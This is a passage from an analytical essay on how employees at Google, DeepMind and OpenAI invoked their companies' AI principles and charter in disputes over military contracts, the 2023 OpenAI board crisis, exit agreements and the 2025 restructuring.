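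In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government bodies. If an Israeli agency had used Google's AI for something on the list of applications Google had promised not to pursue, Google would have had to break either that promise or the contract, and only the contract had another party who could sue. Google's defence was that Nimbus was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. That describes the contract's purpose but doesn't rule out other uses.

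In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 of them within days, and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work. Because it cited workplace conduct rules, Google did not have to show that Nimbus complied with the AI Principles. Staff who protest in the name of a founding text are still bound by the company's other rules, and managers can choose which to enforce.

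In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, signed a letter arguing that military ties went against the lab's mission and Google's AI Principles. The signers, roughly 5% of the lab, asked leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of service. In August signers told Time magazine that they had received no meaningful response.

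The list still had some use, since it obliged Ibrahim, a senior manager, to repeat the commitment in front of staff in nearly the same words. But she met none of the three requests, and she treated the question of customers as a matter for the terms of service, which Google enforces at its own discretion, instead of the Principles. Google deleted the list eight months later.

### The promise made when Google bought DeepMind

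DeepMind's staff had reason to expect stricter limits on military use than the Principles set. When Google bought the lab in 2014, the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Turner, a former research scientist at the lab, attributes those words to Demis Hassabis, a founder who still runs it. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged publicly not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Hassabis signed the pledge personally, as did Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist.

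The acquisition promise was broader than the 2018 list. It covered intelligence work as well as weapons, and made no exception for cases where the benefits outweighed the risks. Being part of a contract should have made it stronger, but a contract protects the people who signed it, and staff who joined later had not. The founders were best placed to insist on the promise, but by 2025 the most prominent of them was a Google executive who had changed his mind.

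According to Turner's essay, Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone, but later decided to build "real trust" and keep taking part in Google's decisions. An executive who takes part in decisions can respond to situations that no one drafting guarantees foresaw. But staff can't see what is said in those discussions, and they lose the protection entirely if the executive comes to agree with the people he was supposed to restrain.

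### The rewrite of February 2025

The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy that Tiku and De Vynck (2025) checked for *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google removed all four items on 4 February.

| Subject | June 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
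| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, beyond a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with such principles |
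| Overall harm | Google will not build technology likely to cause it, but may accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will build AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

The new wording is from Google's *Our AI Principles*, which has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The exception in the first item of the old list is now the general rule. An employee could once have objected that a project was a weapon, and colleagues could have checked that for themselves. Now she would have to argue that the project's risks outweigh its benefits, and her managers will nearly always know more about both.

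Google was only partly open about the revision. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced it in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post mainly about the company's annual responsibility report and safety framework. They wrote that Google was "updating" its Principles and listed the new headings, but did not mention that Google had removed anything. Google also added a note to the 2018 announcement directing readers to the latest version. Journalists had to find the deletion by comparing the two texts. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) worked from screenshots for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, and when they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them the blog post.

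One of the two main reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that industry and governments now had common standards for it. This argument has some force. It made sense to ask about the "principal purpose" of a system built to label drone footage, but a model such as Google's Gemini, which can write emails or analyse intelligence reports, has no principal purpose. Instead of removing the item, Google could have solved that problem by redrafting it to cover particular uses, for instance by ruling out any contract that lets the customer select targets with its models.

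The other reason was geopolitical. Hassabis and Manyika described a "global competition" for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead it and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Many people would agree, but the 2018 text already allowed Google to work with democratic governments, so this argument does not explain why Google needed to drop its promise about surveillance that breaks international norms. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone proves little about motive.

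Google had given staff some warning that the principles might change. In 2018 it promised a "willingness to adapt our approach", and the list in a 2024 copy of its *AI Principles* ended with the remark that it "may evolve". Google's leadership could make the change without anyone else's agreement. Employees had prompted Google to create the list, but they had no vote on revising it and no right to advance notice.

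According to Turner, Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal discussion channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment. On the kindest reading, Hassabis meant that Google had always weighed benefits against risks. The first item on the old list allowed for this, but the item on weapons did not.

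### Classified work and a weaker protest

Google's defence work grew quickly after the rewrite. In July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to win Pentagon awards for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that ran on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for routine office work.

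In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon. One expert added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. The standard has therefore moved from "internationally accepted norms" to whatever American law permits. Lawyers told Nolan that the law currently lets agencies buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance.

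More than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or more senior, had asked Pichai to reject all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power", a concern that neither version of the Principles addresses. They wanted a complete refusal because the Pentagon's classified networks have no connection to Google's systems, so the company can't see what happens on them. This is also a serious objection to the 2025 Principles, which require Google to weigh the foreseeable risks of uses it won't be able to observe.

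The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Since Maven, the market had grown much larger, rivals had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed the social network and many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never announced it internally.

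Layoffs meant employees had more to lose if a refusal failed, and the loss of shared channels made it harder for them to know how many others would join. A third of those who signed the April letter asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, The Next Web reported. Restoring the list would not have fixed either problem. But in 2018 the signers could point out that Google had never agreed in writing to weapons work, whereas by 2026 employees were asking it to reinstate a promise it had deliberately withdrawn.

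Some employees tried other routes. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never gave a verdict. Turner also hoped Dean would threaten to resign, but saw no sign that he did. (Dean left in August, without publicly linking his departure to the contract.) Turner resigned in June and concluded that society can't rely on principled individuals and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. DeepMind's British staff had voted in May to unionise over the military contracts, according to a headline in Fortune's *DeepMind*. A recognised union could at least demand negotiations, which the signers of a letter cannot.

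More staff resigned in October, including Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who objected to both Nimbus and the Pentagon contract (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She told the BBC that she had lost confidence in Google's loyalty to its stated values. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, says a spokesperson replied that Google reviews all public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI Principles. Both sides still appealed to the Principles, though after the rewrite Google could do so much more easily than its critics. Liguori also said that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, and Breese reported that by November she had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

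## The Charter in contracts, pay reviews and the board dispute, 2019 to 2023

Google's staff were appealing to a web page that their managers could rewrite. OpenAI's staff had a firmer basis for appeal for a time, because from March 2019 the company wrote the Charter into the agreements that employees and investors signed. Less than five years later, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. Both the board and the staff said they were acting for the company's mission.

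### The 2019 agreements

OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing, and moved most of its staff there. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

Even a capped return gives people a reason to put money ahead of the Charter, and OpenAI tried to address this in its paperwork. OpenAI (2019) announced that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The documents opened with a large purple box to make this prominent.

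A later, public version of the wording appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set the terms for the units that gave employees their share of OpenAI's profits. Its first page carries a notice that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles will "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The notice adds that the company may never make a profit and is free to reinvest all its cash. Not for Private Gain quotes the same sentence about precedence from the operating agreement of OpenAI's main for-profit company.

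This gave the Charter more legal force than it had as a web page. The for-profit company had a contractual duty to the Charter. The nonprofit's board managed the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold that board to its charitable purpose. Not for Private Gain argued that this arrangement made the Charter enforceable, at least until OpenAI restructured in 2025. Employees had no part in enforcing it. They could still write to an attorney general, and now they could cite a contract when they did.

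A speaker in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* called the charitable purpose "a contractual obligation of the for-profit operations". That is right, but the company owed the obligation to its mission rather than to the employee. She mostly accepted the risk of a loss, by agreeing that OpenAI could follow the Charter even if her units became worthless. That would make it hard for her to complain if it did, and the clause gave her no obvious way to complain if OpenAI ignored the Charter to make her units more valuable.

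Other terms of the 2023 agreement made it risky for her to try. An employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of her claims against the company. If she didn't, it would cancel all her units, including vested ones. If she resigned because she thought OpenAI had broken the Charter, she would have to give up either her units or any claim she had. The company could also force her out as a unit holder if it decided in good faith that keeping her would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel everything she held. If she left and kept her units, she had no vote and no right to inspect the company's books. At most, she could pay an accountant once a year to check that she had received what the company owed her.

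The company's manager, which the nonprofit controlled, also decided who could take part in each sale of employee units, how many they could sell and at what price. Sam Altman signed the agreement as the manager's chief executive. He also signed for the existing members under a power of attorney, so a member could be bound by new terms without signing them personally.

In the earlier example, the engineer had more reason to comply if she would lose shares she had not yet received after a failed refusal. Under this agreement, she might also lose shares she already had. The clause putting the Charter first would do little to strengthen her case, because it covers only conflicts between the Charter and profit. A chief executive who orders a private copy of the company's best model may want it for influence, and can give the order without mentioning money.

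### Pay, hiring and office life

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for an article published in *MIT Technology Review* in early 2020. According to TNW, she reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, and that Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture".

Tying pay to the Charter does more than posting it on a website, because it gives each employee a reason to read the text and lets her assume that her colleagues have read it too. The experiments with emailed policies failed to create this kind of shared knowledge. But an employee's manager normally judges how well she adheres to the Charter, so if she tells him that his project breaches the power pledge, she is criticising the person who rates her. Tying pay to a founding text therefore spreads knowledge of its wording, and probably also the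 managers' interpretation of it.

Hao interviewed nearly three dozen people and concluded that OpenAI's conduct "behind closed doors" did not match what it advocated in public. She wrote that competitiveness and the need for funding had eroded its ideals of transparency and collaboration. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation. Some readers thought she had been unfair. In a forum thread that quotes her findings, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one participant relayed computer scientist Rao Kambhampati's view that the article had the tone of a hit piece without any revelation to justify it. The complaint has some merit as far as the company's conduct goes. The requests for anonymity are more telling, because they suggest that people whose pay depended on the Charter didn't feel free to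 discuss where OpenAI fell short of it.

The mission also helped OpenAI to recruit. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on AI safety, later testified that the aim of benefiting humanity had attracted her (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI ended its 2019 announcement by inviting people who wanted to help "make this mission a reality" to apply for jobs, and it also promised them "startup-like equity". It was appealing to both idealism and financial interest, and it could not know which would prove stronger if they conflicted.

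OpenAI's leaders also used the mission to reassure outsiders. In July 2019 Microsoft became the company's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that if a licence was "contrary to the mission, we won't do it". According to Not for Private Gain, Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that each director had to act to further the mission, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Six months later, the directors dismissed him under the safeguards he had described.

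### The dismissal and the staff letter

The board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman was leaving as chief executive and that Brockman would no longer chair the board. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their statement (OpenAI, 2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. They gave no examples of what he had concealed or misstated. They said that OpenAI was "deliberately structured to advance our mission", and ended the statement by citing the board's responsibility to advance that mission and "preserve the principles of its Charter".

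The board had the authority to fire Altman. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reports that the board answered to no shareholders, and that even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat and learned of the firing a minute before the public did. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his testimony on this point agreed with what Altman had told Congress about the directors' duties.

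Within three days, employees were signing a letter to the board. They wrote that the way it had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported, and that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. They also accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes a longer passage, in which the signers complained that the board had told OpenAI's executives the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

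The signers wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to resign. If the directors refused, the signers might join a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were going to run. Microsoft had assured the signers that it had positions for everyone.

More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 20 November. By that evening, Confino put the number at more than 700 of roughly 750. The next day it was at least 725 of about 770, or 94%, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive.

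Altman returned, and McCauley and Toner left the board. The new chair, Taylor (2023), promised governance procedures "consistent with the importance and complexity of OpenAI's mission". The old board, the staff and the new board all appealed to the mission within two weeks.

### Why nearly everyone signed

The board's failure to explain itself probably mattered a great deal. Even Emmett Shear, whom the directors brought in to replace Murati as interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Employees had less access to the directors than Shear did, and had a general accusation against a leader they knew from people most of them would rarely have met.

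Testimony in Musk's lawsuit indicates that the directors had more information than they shared with staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, who he said was pitting executives against one another. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight, that senior leaders had raised concerns about him, and that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes a wider set of staff memos, which the New Yorker's reporters summed up as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

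McCauley and Toner testified more than two years after the events and had their own decision to defend. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone was dismissed, but it records what he believed and doesn't establish that every allegation was true.

Toner's evidence helps explain why the board found its reasons so hard to convey. She said that there was "no one single cause", and that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" among themselves. A pattern can be a good reason to remove a chief executive, particularly if the directors depend on him for information. But employees could not judge a pattern made up largely of private conversations they had not heard, and could have judged a specific act more easily. At the trial, for example, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others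 that it didn't need one. If the board had been able to show staff something like that in November 2023, some would have known enough about the release to check it.

McCauley testified that the directors received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If those reports were right, the two men were giving employees a simple interpretation of events while the board was offering almost none.

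Employees also had a financial reason to sign. The employee share sale of February 2024 was already pending. Ignoring any dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the previous year's valuation would fetch about $2.8 million in the sale, and few buyers would pay that for a company that was falling apart. Signers who actually moved to Microsoft would have given up their unvested units, but if they expected the board to give in, they could make the threat without expecting to lose them.

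Financial interest doesn't fully explain why employees signed. Units began to vest only after a year, so the newest employees had nothing to sell. Only about 45 people didn't sign, so many of these new employees must have signed. They might have been thinking of future gains, but they might also have feared losing a job they had just started.

Signing the letter was much safer than the refusal the engineer was considering, because Microsoft's offer meant that signers could keep working with the same people under the same leaders even if their side lost. If that reduced the loss in the earlier calculation from 5 to 0.5, with the gain still at 2, she would need to be only 20% sure of enough support, instead of 71%. Once 500 people had signed, anyone would have put the chance of enough support above 20%.

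By then it may have been riskier not to sign. If Altman came back, the few who hadn't signed would be working for him, under an agreement that let the company's manager choose who could sell units. How many people signed for that reason is unknown, and the rapid rise in signatures can't be used to estimate the number, since sincerely angry people would also have signed quickly.

Two of the best-informed signers, Sutskever and Murati, asked for Altman's return despite serious doubts about him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had earlier said that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", and Murati had told staff that she wasn't comfortable about Altman leading them to AGI, according to Hao's account, cited in Fortune (2025). Yet Murati also championed the effort to reinstate him.

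Their behaviour makes more sense if they thought the mission depended on OpenAI surviving. That view is reasonable, because if a lab with a charitable purpose collapses, the field is left to competitors without one. The Charter's commitment to stay at the cutting edge also supports it. Many of the other signers may have reasoned the same way. But saving OpenAI also protected their shares and kept their teams together, so nobody can tell from the letter how much of its support came from conviction. The directors could have tested that by giving staff a detailed explanation and seeing how many changed their minds.

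### What the text could not settle

The remark about destroying the company shows how differently people can interpret the same mission. The signers quoted it as proof that the directors were unfit. A commentary in Fortune (2023) defended the board and noted that its members did hold that view. The text gives them some support, since neither the mission nor the stop-and-assist clause requires OpenAI to be the one that builds AGI. Unit holders had also agreed that the Charter took priority over the value of their units.

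However, most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders, so the directors would not have been handing OpenAI's work to a careful rival. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". It is hard to see how that would serve a duty to humanity.

The same objection applies to the signers. They were appalled that the board would let the company be destroyed, but carrying out their own threat would have destroyed it and moved nearly all of OpenAI's expertise out of the reach of the nonprofit and the Charter. If the staff had applied the Charter strictly, they would have had to explain why working for Microsoft was better for humanity than working for OpenAI under a different chief executive. They did not try to, and their letter didn't rely on any particular clause.

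The board's statement mentioned the Charter only as a whole and did not cite a specific pledge. The directors thought that the chief executive was escaping their oversight of a company that hoped to build AGI, but the Charter's pledge about power concerns uses of AI, and misleading a board is not a use of AI. The Charter does not cover what executives must tell the directors. If it had required the chief executive to report the result of every safety review to the board, staff could have asked whether Altman had done so. Instead, they had to decide who cared more about the mission, and most people will favour the side they already trust.

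In 2019, OpenAI adopted a rule that only directors with no financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. The company recognised that even well-meaning people judge such conflicts badly when their own money is involved. In November 2023, however, the employees in effect decided who would lead OpenAI, and many of them had money at stake. In their defence, they knew the company's work far better than the outside directors did, and they would have had to live with the consequences of a bad decision.

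The board's defeat also shows how much a founding text depends on staff support, even when someone has the legal power to act on it. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that being able to leave would count for little at a company on track to AGI. In 2023 staff were able to reverse a lawful decision within days by threatening to leave, because a large company was ready to hire them all at once. Staff could in principle use the same threat against a leader who was gathering undue power, but they would have to agree quickly that he was doing so, and he might be the person best able to find them new jobs.

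The outcome was discouraging for employees who sided with the old directors or wanted someone independent to hear their concerns. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. An employee who wanted to accuse Altman of breaching the Charter would now have to complain to a board whose predecessors had lost their seats after trying to remove him.

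## OpenAI staff who cited the Charter in public, 2024 to 2026

After the old board's defeat, OpenAI employees who thought the company was neglecting its mission had little reason to expect help from the new directors. Several resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's leaders, but they hardly mentioned the Charter. They began quoting it in 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business and public officials were deciding whether to allow it.

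### The departures of 2024 and the exit agreements

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. He also described the company as "shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity". This resembles the Charter's duty to humanity, but Leike did not cite the Charter or accuse anyone of breaching it.

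The most specific promise at issue, which wasn't in the Charter, was OpenAI's commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to Leike's team. OpenAI disbanded the team the month Leike left, and Not for Private Gain later listed the promise among the commitments the company had broken. The 20% figure made the promise fairly easy to check, but no outsider had the authority to enforce it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, also left that spring. He said he had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it approached AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. He too judged their conduct without citing the Charter or any other document. His departure became important because he refused to sign an agreement.

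Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused with about $2 million at stake, according to Time. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

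These terms made the Charter much less useful to employees. Someone who resigns because she thinks her leaders have violated a founding document often knows exactly what they did and no longer has a manager to fear, but OpenAI had made it very expensive for her to explain. Her former colleagues also couldn't tell whether people who left quietly were content or had agreed to stay quiet.

OpenAI retreated within about a week of Piper's report in Vox. It released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses and told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. Business Insider reported that Vox then published a document he had signed in April 2023, which gave the company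 handling OpenAI's equity broad power over employees' holdings. At least one former employee concluded that Altman had lied, though the signature doesn't prove it, because chief executives do sign long documents without reading them closely.

Staff won this dispute quickly without citing the mission. Everyone could understand what it meant to lose shares for criticising the company, and most employees could imagine it happening to them. Staff have rarely found the stakes as easy to recognise in disputes about the Charter's principles.

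### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for the freedom to raise concerns (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter did not cite the Charter. It quoted OpenAI once, in a note, for its statement that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The signatories used the quotation to show that the companies themselves accepted the danger, not to accuse them of breaking a promise. The notes also include a warning that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but it comes from the British government.

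The signers probably had little faith in founding documents by then. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. That description fits OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had backed down seven months earlier after the company's staff signed a letter opposing it.

They asked companies to commit to four things:

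1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their equity
2. to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. to let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

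William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that its principles were meant to let people address concerns without having to trust the company to handle them properly by itself.

The letter's signers were thinking about a problem much like the engineer's. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many AI risks are not yet regulated. If her company had adopted the second commitment, she could have reported the chief executive's private model anonymously to a director or regulator, without needing 40 colleagues to back her. However, Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that "a system" is causing harm or could do so. The danger in the engineer's case comes from the person who controls the system, so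 she would have to stretch the definition a little. Whoever received her report would also need a standard for judging the chief executive's request, and the power pledge might help provide one.

Everyone who signed while still working at OpenAI did so anonymously. The company had dropped its threat to vested equity less than two weeks earlier, but these signers evidently didn't think it was safe to be identified.

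Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, also gave reasons that did not depend on the Charter. In January 2025 he said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and that a lab that wanted to be responsible could still face rivals willing to cut corners (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had warned about such a race in the 2018 Charter and offered the stop-and-assist clause as a partial answer. Adler called for regulation instead. Less than three months later, he and 11 other former employees asked a federal court to consider the Charter.

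### The brief by twelve former employees

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with full control of operations. The nonprofit would keep shares and fund charitable work. Elon Musk was suing to prevent this. On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) described the brief as backing Musk.

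Lessig filed it for Adler and 11 others, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, mostly on safety and policy. Four of the 11, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the Right to Warn letter by name. The other seven were Rosie Campbell, Todor Markov, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Jeffrey Wu, Richard Ngo and Girish Sastry.

The former employees' first claim, about recruitment, was that OpenAI had regularly assured staff that nonprofit control was "critical" to the mission. Firstpost reported that Altman had used the same word at a company-wide meeting around the end of 2020 to describe the nonprofit's role in putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term gains. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that arrangement.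 NBC San Diego quoted Lessig as writing that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

These recollections came from people who opposed the restructuring, but OpenAI's 2019 agreements and Altman's testimony to Congress support what they said. The twelve also fit Thompson and Bunderson's description of employees who are paid well but still feel cheated when their employer abandons its cause.

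The twelve's second claim was that after the restructuring OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the stop-and-assist clause, because shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". Suppose a careful rival is six months from AGI and OpenAI is a year away. Directors who answer to a charity could stop competing even if OpenAI's shares became worthless, and investors had agreed in writing to accept that risk. Directors of a PBC would have to weigh the shareholders' losses, and only shareholders could sue them over the balance they struck, so the rival would have less reason to believe that OpenAI would stop.

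This is a good argument about incentives, but it makes the old arrangement look more reliable than it was. Nonprofit control made it possible for OpenAI to keep the promise, but it was far from certain that it would. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors couldn't replace one executive against the wishes of a staff with money at stake. Handing those employees' work to a competitor would have been even harder. The clause also depended on OpenAI's own judgment of which rivals were close to AGI and shared its values.

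The twelve came closest to invoking the Charter's pledge on concentration of power when they warned in their brief that a for-profit OpenAI might build powerful AI that was "concentrated among its shareholders". Their concern was who would own the technology and profit from it. Press accounts of the brief don't describe any claim that a particular person was gathering undue power through OpenAI's models.

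### Markov's "smoke screen"

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made the harshest criticism in a three-page declaration. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about the exit agreements. Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about those, he was probably lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. He concluded that the company had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept "idealistic talent while providing no real check" on OpenAI's growth.

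The declaration makes one claim about motive and another about effect, and the evidence for the claim about motive is fairly weak. A chief executive who misleads staff about their equity deserves less trust, but that doesn't show the company adopted the Charter to deceive people. The founders' private emails from 2017 suggest that some of them were sincerely worried about concentrated power. Greg Brockman wrote in 2018 that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool, but leaders can believe in a principle and also use it to recruit.

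Markov's argument about the Charter's effect was better supported. The Charter had not prevented the exit agreements, under which people risked their savings if they argued that OpenAI had broken its principles. It had also not helped the board explain itself in November 2023. A charter that attracts idealistic people without restraining their leaders could be worse than no charter, because those people might otherwise have worked somewhere with better safeguards or pressed harder for them.

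Markov worked for a competitor, which gave him a possible motive to damage OpenAI. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, which would lose value if Musk won. The Decoder reported that he wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that the nonprofit needed to keep control. Leike also objected to the restructuring, saying that it was not what he had signed up for and that the nonprofit needed to "uphold the OpenAI mission". He had complained about safety culture without needing to cite the mission, but it was the obvious thing to cite once the dispute was about who controlled the company.

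OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. This did not address the twelve's objection that the nonprofit would lose the power to act on its mission. They accepted that the nonprofit would survive and that its mission statement might keep its wording.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief. She was ruling on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. Earlier in the case, when Musk asked for an immediate order to stop the restructuring, she had accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group that also opposed the restructuring.

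Her decision was therefore not a ruling on the Charter or on whether OpenAI had misled its recruits. But it shows a problem for staff who want a court to hear them. Their knowledge is mostly of facts, such as what a chief executive promised at a meeting. A court hears such evidence when a party calls a witness, and employees without standing can't decide when that happens or what the case is about.

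### The letter to the attorneys general

Twelve days after Lessig filed the brief, the letter *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Its signers included ten former OpenAI employees, five of whom were among the twelve on the brief, as well as law professors, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups.

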